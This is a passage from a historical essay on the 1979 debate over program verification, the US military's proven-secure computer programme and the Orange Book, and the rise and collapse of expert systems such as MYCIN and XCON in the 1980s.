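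The critics were probably right that people wouldn't read program proofs, but this matters less than they thought. Maurer said that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, recalled that researchers had always expected the proofs to be too long and dull to check by hand, so they wanted computers to check them. The dispute is therefore about how much computers can do.

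De Millo and colleagues cited Albert Meyer's result that a computer able to decide every formula of up to a thousand bits in one simple theory would have to fill the observable universe, even if its components were the size of protons. Maurer answered that a particular formula can still be proved even if not every formula can be decided. He agreed that full automation was impossible for all but the simplest programs. For real machine-language programs, people had to supply notes at least as long as the program. The argument about automation is the part of the 1979 case that has held up worst. Aktagon's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, which summarises a 2026 reappraisal, describes tools built on language models as rapidly closing the gap. Its example is Igor Konnov's proof, in the proof assistant Lean, that the Ben-Or protocol is safe.

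The critics next objected to specifications, and this objection has held up. Somebody has to turn what people want into a formal statement, and that step cannot itself be formal. The requirements can be complicated, as with the French national railway's payroll, which had more than 3,000 pay rates. A specification is a useful check only if it is independent of the program, but in real projects people keep changing each to fit the other. In the sorting example, a programmer who cannot prove that the routine keeps the right elements can delete that clause from the specification, and the proof will then succeed.

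Maurer conceded most of this. He said that he and most of the field had once overlooked the difference between verification and validation, and now accepted that proof applies only to verification. He expected verified programs to make mistakes such as posting a cheque for $0.00 because nobody had programmed them not to.

Richard Hill of the market research company A.C. Nielsen thought this settled the practical question. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing departments, which spent 48 percent of their staff hours maintaining and enhancing programs, but only 17 percent of that time on emergency fixes and routine debugging. On those figures, perfect proofs could have saved about 8 percent of staff hours after a program went into use, before counting the time spent on the proofs.

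The 2026 reappraisal is more critical of the point about independence. When a program and its specification conflict, people decide which one to change, and finding the conflict is itself useful. That seems right, as long as whoever decides understands what the deleted clause was for.

Finally, the critics argued that real systems change too fast. Because changing one line can break a program, they saw no reason to think that verifying a modified program would be easier than starting again, or that a large proof could be built from small ones. This was their weakest argument, and Hoare had answered it ten years earlier. If a large program relies only on a subroutine's specification, a programmer can replace the subroutine with any other that meets that specification, and the rest of the proof still holds. Maurer made the same reply, though he admitted that the reasoning became doubtful for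 some ways of passing data to subroutines.

In 1979 nobody had verified, for example, a system that printed real cheques and was written in Cobol, the main language of business computing. Maurer offered to verify a two-page cheque-writing program for about $10,000 and agreed that this was not worth the money. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis answered that there was no objective evidence that proof worked even as well as casual testing, and that "all we have to go on" was testimonials from verifiers. The challenge was fair, and none of the letters contained such evidence.

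"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) argued that programmers should aim for reliability through reuse and review by other people, just as engineers build bridges that stand without first proving them perfect. It warned that designers who believed in a proof would remove safeguards, as the designers of the Euclid programming language had begun to do. Commenting later on his 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, Lamport said the article made excellent observations and drew some wrong conclusions. In his view, it set a sensible engineering approach against a fantasy of verification that only the most naive proponents held, of whom there were "unfortunately, quite a few".

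The critics later narrowed their claim. In 1979 they wrote about verifications "no matter how obtained" and said that a verifier's message about a real program would never read "VERIFIED". In *Too Much Debate*, De Millo and Lipton (2010) stood by a smaller prediction that human-written proofs of real systems would not work. They also asked where the formal specification of Windows 7 was. By then an Australian team had used Isabelle to verify seL4, the small core of an operating system, a result that the 1979 wording had ruled out.

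### Fetzer and the physical machine

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a more basic objection in *Program verification* (1988). He accepted that people can prove things about an algorithm, because it is an abstract method. But he argued that a running program is a physical process, and that people can learn how physical things behave only from experience. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". In the division example, algebra shows that the remainder comes out right if the machine subtracts correctly, but not that a particular chip will subtract correctly.

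In *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and blamed the editors for printing it. They complained that Fetzer had attacked a goal nobody held and had cited no publication promising absolute certainty. Fetzer replied that he had cited Hoare and Dijkstra. He also called the ten a gang and compared them to religious zealots. Peter Denning, the editor in chief, answered that four computer scientists had reviewed the article and that Fetzer had revised it four times.

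In 1969 Hoare wrote of "mathematical certainty" and meant it to extend to the hardware, but he also said his confidence was limited by the reliability of the electronics, which is much of what Fetzer was saying. Some quotations made Hoare sound bolder than he was. *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (September 1989), by the logician Jon Barwise, reprinted Hoare's sentence about working out everything a program will do from its text, but without the words "in any given environment". Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, noticed the omission. He also pointed out that Fetzer had quoted a later essay in which Hoare called computers mathematical machines, but had left out Hoare's next remark, that "all the actual evidence is against" such principles.

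The useful replies to Fetzer granted his premise. Bevier, Smith and Young wrote that a physical logic gate does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but that the gap is small, and that anyone who rejects proofs for this reason must reject mathematical physics too. Barwise agreed that a proof is about a mathematical model of the computer, and that people need separate evidence that the model fits. He thought models of computers were better than most, and he worried far more about models of the users and the surroundings.

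McCarthy's example was a program that tells pilots when to land. People can prove that it gives the right instructions for the signals it receives. Safe landings also depend on the sensors, the radios and the pilots following instructions. A proof can include these factors only as assumptions, or as theories of how pilots and aeroplanes behave. On this account, verification is a branch of applied mathematics and has the same limits as other applied mathematics.

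Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a cheekier answer. Every program on every machine meets a specification that any behaviour would satisfy, and the proof takes one step. This refutes the literal claim that nobody can verify a running program, but the proof is about as useful as the sorting program that returns zeros.

Fetzer's position was much milder than his opponents made out. He told ten of them that he did not think verification useless, only that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it guarantees performance. Few people would now disagree. The journal asked Brian Randell and John Dobson to sort out the argument, and they found that proponents had oversold verification. The dispute became practical when people sold chips as verified, as they did with the VIPER microprocessor in the 1980s.

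### Did the critics cost the field its funding?

Some people think the 1979 article set back program verification. In 2021 the blog Computational Complexity reported on a debate about the article and listed among the article's effects that funders cut money for program verification and that people steered students away from the field. Vardi recalled in a 2010 editorial, *More Debate, Please!*, that the article persuaded many computer scientists that the field was futile. Neither source gives a figure or names an agency or a cancelled project.

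The dates are also a problem. The University of Washington slides date the fall in interest from the late 1970s, without giving evidence, but the article came out only in May 1979. The best contemporary account is a letter of November 1979 from H. Lienhard, of the Swiss company Landis & Gyr. He wrote that automatic verification, "much heralded only a few years ago", had turned out to be impossible for anything beyond toy programs. This suggests that some people in industry were disappointed before the article appeared. But it is only one letter, its writer was praising the attack, and it doesn't mention money. Another reader, a business manager named Allan Pomerantz, thanked the authors for explaining why he should not look for proofs of his company's programs.

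Work on program proof continued despite the criticism. In December 1979 the trade newsletter EDP Analyzer was still telling managers that formal verification did the job of testing "much more effectively". The National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research supported Boyer and Moore's work on *Program Verification* at the University of Texas in the 1980s. Barwise wrote in 1989 that people were spending millions of dollars a year on the field.

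De Millo and Lipton themselves complained that verification researchers met the article with "stony silence" and hardly cited it between 1979 and 1990. If so, it is unlikely to have driven many of them out. They also suggest that the field quietly adopted their arguments and made its claims "less sweeping". The claims did shrink, but Maurer published his distinction between the two kinds of correctness in February 1977, only a month after the conference version of the article, so he probably reached it independently.

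The attack seems to have damaged the field's standing among outsiders, but the evidence that it reduced funding is weak. None of these accounts includes yearly grant totals, which would settle the matter. The lack of results probably did more harm than the philosophical criticism. More than twenty years after the first attempts at automatic program verification, Maarten van Emden wrote in an editorial that it had so far had no practical impact.

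Richard Clayton wrote in *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks* (Times Higher Education, 2002), a review of Donald MacKenzie's history of computer proof, that the usual research funds were drying up just as money began to pour in from the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service. The agency wanted proof that its computers would never leak secrets.

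## Proven-secure computers for the US military, 1972–1990

The US military paid people to prove real programs correct while academics argued over whether anyone could. Its officers wanted computers that would never show a secret to the wrong person, which testing could not guarantee. Their programme left the clearest funding record of any early work in formal methods, because officials and companies repeatedly gave figures for it.

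### The Anderson report

The security problem began with time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once from separate terminals. A general's top secret file and a clerk's payroll program could now sit in the same memory. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) told a conference that the military had to treat users' programs as hostile. Commercial systems could not withstand such programs, and whenever a "tiger team" of friendly experts tried to break into one, the team succeeded.

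In 1972 the Air Force asked a panel for a computer security plan. James Anderson, a consultant, reported in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) that someone who knew a system could find and exploit a flaw for under $3,000, including a month's work and less than $1,000 of computer time. The panel expected at least one flaw to remain after every known one was repaired, so repairs would raise the attacker's cost only to about $8,000. Repairing one large system had recently taken more than 250 changes and 10 to 15 person-years.

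Since the Air Force could not trust its computers to keep users apart, it bought separate machines for separate jobs, ran classified work at night with the terminals disconnected, and cleared everybody to the level of the most secret file. The panel put the waste at about $100 million a year. It started from the $342 million a year that the Air Force spent on data-processing staff and equipment, added $5 million for physical security, and estimated that the precautions raised the cost of an average system by 40 percent. If $347 million is 40 percent too high, the proper cost is about $248 million and the excess is $99 million. (A footnote describes the waste as 40 percent of the total, which would be $139 million, so the panel probably meant the first calculation.)

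The 40 percent figure was the panel's own rough estimate, from a range of 10 percent to over 100 percent. If many of those systems held nothing secret, the waste was smaller. But the proposed remedy was cheap by comparison. A prototype of a secure system would cost $8 million over six years, and the whole plan, including secure terminals, encryption equipment and longer-term research, would cost about $29.5 million.

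### What the kernel had to prove

Roger Schell, the Air Force major who had commissioned the study, proposed putting every security check into one small program, the security kernel, which would run directly on the hardware and approve or refuse every attempt by another program to reach any data. Mistakes in the rest of the operating system would then not compromise security. The panel required that the kernel be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse completely. One Honeywell operating system that the panel examined had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, while a demonstration kernel by the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit contractor, had about 1,000.

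The panel wanted a small kernel because testing could not show that a system was secure. If a tiger team failed to break in, that showed only that this team had failed. Anderson wrote that "program-proving techniques" could help show that the model, the design and the finished program matched.

A proof needs a specification, so somebody had to say exactly what "secure" meant. David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE supplied the standard answer in the mid-1970s. It had two main rules:

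- No read up. A program working for someone with secret clearance can read files marked secret or lower, but not top secret ones.
- No write down. A program that is reading a secret file can write only to files marked secret or higher.

The military had never needed the second rule for paper, because it trusted cleared people not to copy secrets into open files. It could not trust programs in the same way. A Trojan horse is a program that does a useful job while secretly doing another, such as copying whatever its user opens into a file that anyone can read. The second rule prevents this copying.

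Bell and LaPadula proved that if a system starts out secure and every step obeys the rules, it stays secure. The reasoning is the same as for the loop invariant in Hoare's division program, and it made the job look manageable because people could check each kernel operation once. By 1979 Schell was telling Air Force readers that the kernel's design was "penetration-proof". *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, MacKenzie and Pottinger's (1997) history of the programme, shows that he added in brackets the condition that was hardest to meet, that the kernel "precisely follows the model".

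The rules themselves also turned out to be a doubtful specification. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary System Z, which responds to any request by lowering every user and every file to the lowest security level. Everybody can then read everything without breaking a rule. McLean claimed that Bell and LaPadula's theorem held for this system. Specialists disagreed about whether it refuted the model, but System Z has the same fault as the sorting program that returns zeros. It meets the stated rules because they leave out a requirement that everyone took for granted, that security levels should not change without good reason.

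### The 1976 cutoff and the 1978 initiative

Schell's main project, Guardian, was to rebuild Multics, a time-sharing system from MIT that Honeywell sold, around a security kernel. The Air Force, ARPA and Honeywell shared the funding. Steven Lipner, a member of Anderson's panel, recalls in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that some senior Air Force executives thought industry would solve any problem worth solving. Air Force headquarters never fully funded Guardian, and by 1976 the arrangement had collapsed with the design barely begun.

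According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the Air Force suddenly stopped funding computer security that year. They suggest that Schell's superiors may not have seen why one service should pay to solve a problem shared by the whole Department of Defense. Funding for the field was precarious anyway. Marvin Schaefer, later chief scientist of the government's computer security centre, writes in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that officials cancelled many studies in the 1970s to buy weapons and equipment.

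The 1976 cutoff was a real loss, but it does not count as a winter. The Anderson plan ran until 1978, so its results were not yet due, and the Air Force's doubts were mainly about who should be responsible for the work. Other agencies also kept funding research. The NSA was already funding work at SRI International, a research institute in California. By the late 1970s ARPA, where Stephen Walker ran computer security, was paying for all or part of at least four kernel projects.

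In 1978 Walker moved to the office of the Secretary of Defense and launched the Computer Security Initiative. Under it, manufacturers rather than the government would pay to develop secure computers, as part of their normal business, and the government would evaluate them without charge. Walker still spent public money on verification. He wrote in 1980 that supporting it was the initiative's "single primary technology development activity", because the supply of trustworthy systems depended on it more than on anything else.

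Walker proposed to put the evaluation centre in a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards. When he explained this to Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, Inman pounded his desk and said he would go to the President to stop it. Inman then offered to house the centre at the NSA, where it opened in 1981 with Schell as its deputy director.

### What the projects delivered

SRI's project began in 1973 under the name Provably Secure Operating System. The team specified a whole operating system, not just a kernel, in a 400-page document. They did much of the work of proving that the specification obeyed the security rules, and some of the work of proving that the program matched it. In their final report, in 1980, they suggested that the initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system", since they had designed it so that somebody might one day complete the proofs.

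A group at the University of California at Los Angeles (UCLA) started from the opposite end, trying to verify the lowest-level code of a kernel that would let the Unix operating system run securely on a small computer. The group verified 35 to 40 percent of the kernel and said that verifying all of it was feasible given sufficient resources, but nobody finished the job.

Autodin II, a planned network for messages of different security levels, mattered more because the Department of Defense meant to use it. Late in 1976 the department chose a team led by Western Union over a rival. The team proposed a kernel and formal verification, while the rival wanted to add encryption to something like the existing Arpanet. The department had not properly defined "kernel" or said what kind of formal specification it expected, and there was a court fight over what "formal specification" meant.

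Clark Weissman worked for the System Development Corporation, the company on the team with the most experience of secure systems. He recalled that on early projects like this one the programmers treated the formal specifications as code and could not understand them. The company then gave the specifications to mathematicians, who worked separately from the programmers. The two groups "were in a race to finish, and code won". The mathematicians ended up deriving the specifications from the code, so the specifications were nearly useless as a check.

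Autodin II eventually got its security certification, but it was two and a half years late, and by then officials had doubts about its cost and whether it could survive an attack. In 1982 the department cancelled it and went back to the encryption plan.

Two other projects had firm dates. In *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* (1980), Walker expected a production-quality kernel version of Unix that autumn and a kernel version of IBM's VM/370 by the end of the year. Ten years later, Lipner listed only two general-purpose operating systems that had passed evaluation at the higher levels, Multics and a Honeywell machine called SCOMP.

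The best result of the period was the verification of a smaller program, the Encrypted Packet Interface, which had over 4,000 lines. Its developers completed the verification of the code itself using Gypsy, a system by Donald Good's group at the University of Texas. *Comparing Gypsy and the Boyer-Moore Logic for Specifying Secure Systems* (Kaufmann and Young, 1987) describes Gypsy as a relative of the programming language Pascal in which people write a program and its specification together and then prove that they agree.

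Their short example shows what such a proof covers. The program computes a factorial, which is the product of all the whole numbers up to n, so the factorial of 4 is 24. The specification requires n to be zero or more. The program sets a counter and a result to 1, then repeats these steps:

1. Multiply the result by the counter.
2. If the counter equals n, stop.
3. Otherwise add 1 to the counter.

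With input 4, the result goes 1, 2, 6, 24 and the program stops. With input 0, which the specification allows, the counter starts at 1 and never equals 0, so the program never stops. The theorem is still true because, like Hoare's, it covers only runs that finish. This gap is less serious than it sounds for a security kernel, because a kernel that hangs reveals no secrets, though it stops everyone from working.

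### Trusted subjects and covert channels

Even a finished proof that a kernel enforced the two rules would have left secrets at risk, partly because no usable system could obey the rules everywhere. For example, the program that queues documents for the printers has to read top secret documents, so it runs at the top secret level. The rule against writing down forbids it to put an unclassified document in the queue for the unclassified printer. Designers therefore exempted such programs from the rule and called them trusted subjects. Each one needed its own proof that it never mixed documents of different levels, even when a hostile user tried to trick it. Honeywell's SCOMP had about 10,000 lines of code in its kernel and another 10,000 in trusted software outside it, so the exceptions doubled the code that had to be correct.

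Covert channels, which pass information through features of the computer that nobody designed for communication, were harder to deal with. Suppose a Trojan horse running at the top secret level and a spy's unclassified program can both open the same unclassified file. The Trojan horse may read the file but not write to it. Most systems stop one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. So the spy's program tries to write to the file every second, and records a 1 if the attempt fails because the Trojan horse is reading the file, or a 0 if it succeeds. The Trojan horse can send a secret this way, one bit at a time, and neither program breaks either rule.

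At one signal a second, a page of 2,000 characters takes about four and a half hours to send, but a 56-bit encryption key takes less than a minute.

Designers could close individual channels by giving each user a separate share of the machine's resources, but this slowed the computer for everyone. The team that built the VM/370 kernel concluded that designers could at best reduce the channels to "acceptable bandwidths". A theoretical result of 1976 showed that no procedure could certify the safety of every possible protection system, though particular systems might still be certified.

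Because of these problems, Schaefer recalls, researchers stopped calling such systems secure and started calling them trusted. Walker used "trusted" in the title of his 1980 paper, where he wrote that "absolute security cannot be achieved". A year earlier, Schell had been calling the kernel design penetration-proof.

### The Orange Book

In August 1983 the centre published its rules for evaluating computers, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after its cover. The table gives the main requirement for each class and the number of evaluations completed between 1984 and 1998, added up from Lipner's yearly figures. Several products were evaluated more than once.

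| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| D | None (for products that failed the higher classes) | – |
| C1 | Users identify themselves and control who can see their files | 1 |
| C2 | As C1, with a record of what each user does | 32 |
| B1 | Security labels on files, and rules that enforce them | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the rules, wider enforcement, and attention to covert channels | 6 |
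| B3 | A well-isolated kernel, with a convincing argument that its specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | As B3, with a formal proof that the specification fits the model | 4 |
| A2 (dropped) | A proof that the program fits the specification | – |

A1 therefore required a company to prove properties of its design but not of its code. Earlier plans had gone further. In 1979 Grace Nibaldi of MITRE had outlined levels that would extend proof to the program and analysis to the machine instructions. The first draft of the Orange Book, in May 1982, kept a class for verified code, called A2. Schaefer, who helped to write the book, reports that the draft described A1 as just at the state of the art and A2 as far beyond it. The writers named an existing or planned system as an example for every class except A2. They kept A2 in every draft but dropped it from the published book, because they would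 have had to redefine it anyway if verifying code ever became practical.

Robert Boyer and J Moore, whose theorem prover several of these projects used, wrote in 1985 that nobody should trust a program with a verified design until somebody had shown that the running program implemented that design. They especially distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code while another wrote specifications and checked them for security, a practice they called a "travesty of mathematical proof". Defenders of the practice had told them that it at least gave the government better documentation.

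Peter Neumann, who had worked on SRI's operating system, thought it sensible to start by proving the design. By the time anyone had proved a whole system, he said, the manufacturer would be selling a version three or four releases newer. A proof about the code was also worthless if the specification was wrong. He thought the purpose of proof was to find design flaws while people could still fix them.

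Neumann was right about where to spend a limited budget to find the most mistakes, but Boyer and Moore were right about what a buyer could conclude. The Orange Book was a guide for purchasing officers, and the name of its top rating, A1 "verified design", encouraged them to think that the machine itself had been mathematically proven secure. A1 would have misled fewer people if it had been presented as a very thorough design review.

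### How long would a code proof have taken?

The decision to drop A2 looks reasonable given how slow code verification was and how large kernels could be. MacKenzie and Pottinger cite a 1987 estimate, based on the Encrypted Packet Interface, that a trained specialist could verify 2 to 6 lines of code per working day. The largest kernel of the period, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) wrote for its VAX computers, had almost 50,000 executable statements.

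- At 6 lines a day, 50,000 lines take about 8,300 working days.
- At 2 lines a day, they take 25,000 working days.
- With 240 working days in a year, that is roughly 35 to 105 person-years.

This calculation counts each statement as one line, and it assumes that nobody changes the code during the proof and that the rate for a 4,000-line program would hold for one twelve times as long. Larger programs tend to have more parts that depend on one another, so the true figure was probably higher, unless the tools improved a great deal. The same 1987 estimate put the number of qualified specialists at fewer than 200. A team of ten, more than 5% of them, would have needed three and a half to ten years.

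The Department of Defense could have afforded such a sum, but a proof that took ten years would have described a computer that nobody made any more.

Even proving a design was slow. The first machine to earn A1 was SCOMP, in 1985, and the people who verified it found the tools slow, hard to use and unable to handle a complex specification in full, so they did some of the analysis by hand. The System Development Corporation did better with Blacker, a set of devices to protect the military's data network. Because of its earlier failures, the company taught the programmers the formal notation and had the mathematicians check the design documents and the code, which uncovered problems early. Even so, the team wrote and proved each specification about three times on average before it was right. Encryption was a large part of the devices' purpose, but the developers left it out of the formal proof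 because they judged that proving it was beyond the state of the art.

### Why so few people bought them

Of the 76 evaluations on Lipner's list, 60 were at C2 or B1 and only four at A1. The programme's planners had expected manufacturers to start with C2, move up quickly, and find eager customers for the higher classes.

Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP and never broke even. When the company planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that the market for an A1 system might be 5 percent larger, at best, than the market for a B3 one. The two classes differed mainly in the formal proof, so this estimate is about as close as anyone came to measuring what the proof was worth to customers. Honeywell dropped the formal work and aimed for B3.

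DEC's kernel is the most instructive failure because the technology mostly worked. DEC conceived the project in 1981, had a research prototype running by 1984 and began full field tests with customers late in 1989. The tests went very well, and the developers were confident of an A1 rating, though they had never finished the formal specification, which would have run to over 12,000 lines. DEC cancelled the product in 1990. Lipner, the manager who made the decision and so had reason to defend it, said there were too few buyers, but some of his colleagues thought there were enough.

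Several things had reduced the number of buyers:

- The product was late. DEC was offering a secure time-sharing system to customers who had largely moved to individual workstations. It ran on hardware near the end of its life and could not connect to Ethernet, by then a common type of office network.
- Export controls shut out foreign customers. Selling a B3 or A1 system abroad required permission that was hard to get, even for close NATO allies. The government restricted the approved proof tools too, and some theorem provers counted as auxiliary military equipment.
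- Evaluation took years. Blacker began in 1984 and got its rating in 1991, after five years of scrutiny. Slow evaluation cannot be the main reason for DEC's lateness, though, since the company took about eight years to reach its field tests.
- The government did not buy what it had asked for. A Honeywell engineer recalled invitations to bid that implied strong security, after which officials waived or diluted the requirement.

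Slow development and evaluation made secure machines expensive and outdated, so few were sold, and low sales kept the price of each one high. The 1970s projects at SRI and UCLA stopped because the proofs were too hard, but DEC stopped its project because it expected to lose money.

The original economic case had also weakened. In 1972 computers were expensive, and the Air Force was wasting money on extra ones. Anderson's panel predicted that they would become almost free, so that each user could have one, although it thought people would still need to share data securely. Once hardware was cheap, giving each level of secrecy its own machine was clumsy but affordable. Few customers outside the military had levels of secrecy. Banks cared more about preventing unauthorised changes to their records than about hiding them, and they were content with the sort of controls that C2 required.

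Some military users did not like the rules either. A message system based on Bell and LaPadula's model proved almost unusable when the Naval Research Laboratory tried it out, according to Lipner. By the late 1980s the centre was campaigning for "C2 by '92", which asked manufacturers for a level near the bottom of the scale.

### What happened to the money in the 1990s

In 1990 the NSA merged the centre's research and evaluation work into its communications security side. The Cold War was ending, defence budgets fell, and the Pentagon looked for ordinary commercial products that were good enough. By the mid-1990s design proof was no more common in practice than it had been ten years before, and proof of code had never become a requirement. Honeywell's security division became a separate company, Secure Computing Corporation. Funding in the 1970s is well documented, but neither MacKenzie and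 Pottinger nor Lipner says how much the university and contract research groups later lost, so their accounts don't show whether the verification groups had a winter. The market for high-assurance computers certainly had one, although disappointed promises were only part of the reason.

Lipner thinks the Orange Book sent researchers and manufacturers into "blind alleys", among them formal models of the military's secrecy rules, and that the costs outweighed the benefits. He also points out that by the late 1990s evaluated products were doing no better under attack than others. That is a fair criticism of the evaluation scheme, but it is little evidence about whether proof works, because nearly all of those products were in classes that required no proof.

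MacKenzie and Pottinger were more hopeful in 1997. They expected skills from the security projects to carry over to systems where a fault could kill people, with Europe playing a larger part. Britain's Ministry of Defence had already tried a processor that came with a proof.

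## Expert systems and the collapse of the late 1980s

While DEC's security engineers were building a kernel that few customers would buy, the company's factories were relying on XCON, the best-known commercial AI program of the decade. XCON was an expert system that checked and completed customers' orders for DEC computers, and it saved the company money. Investors and governments took it as a sign that expert systems would soon do the work of experts in many other fields. By 1990 that belief had collapsed, and AI had lost much of its funding and reputation.

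### How an expert system works

An expert system stores knowledge about one subject as a list of if-then rules. A separate, general program, the inference engine, works out which rules apply to a given case.

The classic example is MYCIN, which Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford built to diagnose blood infections. Lecture slides from MIT reproduce its Rule 27. The rule applies if an organism is gram negative (the result of a standard laboratory stain), is rod-shaped and is anaerobic (it grows without oxygen). In that case there is "suggestive evidence (.7)" that it is Bacteroides, a kind of bacterium. MYCIN reasons backwards from the question:

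1. The goal is to identify the organism, so MYCIN looks for rules that end in an identity. Rule 27 is one.
2. Rule 27 needs three facts. MYCIN tries to get them from other rules or by asking the doctor.
3. If all three hold, MYCIN records Bacteroides with a strength of 0.7 and moves on to other rules, which may support a different organism.

The 0.7 is not a measured frequency, although it looks like a probability. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that expert systems calculated their confidence from arbitrarily assigned rules.

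XCON reasoned forwards from a customer's order. A typical order for DEC's VAX-11/780 computer had about 90 components, including cabinets, disk drives and cables. Somebody had to check that they worked together, add whatever was missing, and decide where each one went. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote the program that took over this job, at first under the name R1. McDermott (1980), in *R1*, translates two of its rules into English. One of them amounts to this:

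- If the current task is attaching devices to controllers, and the order has an unattached disk drive with two ports,
- and there are two controllers of the right type with nothing attached to them,
- then attach the drive to both, and record that each controller now supports one device.

Suppose an order has one such drive and two free controllers. The program finds that this rule matches its list of facts about the order and carries it out. This changes the list, so the program compares its rules with the list again and finds another match. If the order had a second two-port drive, the same rule could not apply to it, because neither controller would still be free. Another rule would have to cover that case, perhaps by adding controllers to the order. An average order took 1,056 of these steps and two and a half minutes of computer time.

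At almost every step, the facts already in the list were enough to pick a correct next move, so XCON rarely had to try a path and back out of it. The one exception was the order in which to place certain circuit boards. XCON therefore avoided the combinatorial explosion that had troubled Lighthill, as much because of the job as because of the program. Most expert work does not provide enough information to settle each step in advance.

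### What XCON saved and what it cost

McDermott began in December 1978. He spent five or six days learning the basics from DEC's staff, read two manuals, and within about four months had a version of the program with fewer than 200 rules about VAX computers. It handled the simplest orders and made many mistakes on the rest. Over the next four months, specialists pointed out the mistakes, and McDermott traced each one to a rule, which he corrected or split into separate rules for different situations.

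In late 1979, six experts checked the program's work on 50 orders, spending one to two hours on each. They found 12 errors in its knowledge. The developers fixed the rules and reran the orders, and the program got them all right. That result is weak evidence of how it would handle new orders, because the fixes were based on the same 50. DEC's use of the program is stronger evidence. The company put it to work in January 1980, had used it on more than 500 orders by June, and was still using it at the end of the decade.

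DEC said XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, as Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM. DEC dropped an earlier step of review and testing, which cut months from delivery times. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gave a figure of $25 million a year for XCON alone. DEC was selling to the AI market by then, so it had a reason to advertise the savings, but it also kept paying for the program.

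Polit, a member of DEC's AI staff, writes in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC found that it could not simply take XCON from Carnegie Mellon and run it. The engineers it chose to maintain the program were not AI specialists, and none of them knew the language it was written in. They needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could take over. DEC later set up a training programme for maintainers, with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

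Meanwhile, XCON grew from about 750 rules in 1980 to about 1,000 when DEC's staff took over, and then to 2,500. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that it had 6,200 rules by 1987, and that about half of them changed every year because DEC's products did. XCON still performed well, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC was writing a replacement in a new language designed to make maintenance easier.

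By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. If all of them had worked only on XCON, each would have changed about one rule a week. At $150,000 each, probably a high figure for 1989, they would have cost just under $9 million a year. So XCON was very likely a good investment for DEC, even if the company overstated the savings. But DEC spread the cost over nearly every computer it sold, and few other companies had a problem so large, so repetitive and so well documented.

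The same difficulty appeared at AT&T, which built a similar program for telephone equipment. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) reports that some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as DEC's. The developers also could not choose when to update the program, because it could not take orders for a new product until they had added it. AT&T responded by storing facts about products in a form that the computer could check for contradictions, which caught many mistakes before anyone used the program.

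Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of highly skilled professionals, and Haigh says that he still claims this. XCON's first release, which had 480 rules about configuration, fits the claim, but its later growth does not. XCON also dealt only with the assembly of one company's computers.

### Outside the domain

Expert systems were also brittle, meaning they gave unreliable answers at or beyond the edge of their subject. A rule applies whenever its conditions match, and nothing in Rule 27 tests whether the case is one its writers had in mind. A human specialist who meets a strange case can fall back on general knowledge, or at least notice that the case is strange.

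Researchers knew that one possible remedy was to have the program reason from basic facts about the subject instead of from ready-made rules. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, called this the high road and said that such systems were usually too slow for large practical problems. The systems that companies used mostly relied on ready-made tactics.

Doug Lenat tried another remedy with the Cyc project, which set out to write down everyday knowledge by hand. Lenat thought it would take about 2,000 person-years to enter an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge, after which the system could learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. The work began in the mid-1980s at an American industrial consortium, and a private company took it over in 1994. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules, but it never became able to learn on its own as Lenat had hoped. One difficulty was that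 nobody could make a single knowledge base consistent.

### Japan, the United States and Britain

Governments put money into AI because each was afraid of falling behind. Japan went first with its Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982 and cost about $400 million over ten years. The project aimed to build computers that were designed for logical reasoning and could understand people talking in ordinary language.

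Feigenbaum led a very successful campaign to present the project as an economic threat to the United States. He argued that without massive public investment in expert systems, Japan would overtake America in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. He wanted "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". He had cofounded three companies in the field, so he stood to gain from this investment.

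DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which started in 1983 and spent roughly an extra $1 billion over the following decade. The agency promised Congress direct military uses, including self-driving vehicles. Haigh, drawing on a history of the programme by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, says the plan rested on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would work on a large scale once computers were faster. For expert systems at least, this was a poor assumption, because a faster computer would have run XCON's rules more quickly, but people would still have had to rewrite half of them every year.

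Britain's Alvey programme, also launched in 1983, had £350 million for five years, £200 million from the government and the rest from industry. It funded AI under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems", and formal methods as part of software engineering. The totals for Alvey and Strategic Computing don't show how much either field received, because Alvey also paid for work on microchips and on how people use computers, and Strategic Computing also covered microelectronics and parallel supercomputers.

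Private investors also put money into expert systems. Senator puts investment in the field at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. Peter Hart, who ran an AI laboratory for the oilfield services company Schlumberger before cofounding a startup in 1983, recalled that new expert system companies seemed to appear about once a week.

### The 1984 panel

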